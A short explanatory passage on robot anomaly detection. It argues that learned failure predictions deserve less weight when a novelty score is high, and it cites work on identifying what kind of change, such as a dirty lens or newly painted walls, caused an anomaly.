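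The novelty score and the failure prediction also shouldn't count as independent. A network that predicts failure learns from familiar images, so its prediction is least reliable when the scene is new. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. A low predicted risk of failure should therefore carry less weight when the novelty score is high. For a robot near people, it may be safer to slow down until someone has checked the change.

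A novelty signal alone also doesn't show what has changed. *DEEDEE* (2025) presents a detector that uses two features where an earlier one used hundreds, and suggests from its results that many types of anomaly affect an agent's experience in related ways. If so, a dirty lens and a worn tyre may produce similar scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes an attempt to identify the type of change in images, because even changes in appearance differ in their risks and in the right response. For example, an operator can wipe a dirty lens, but newly painted walls may require retraining or no action.
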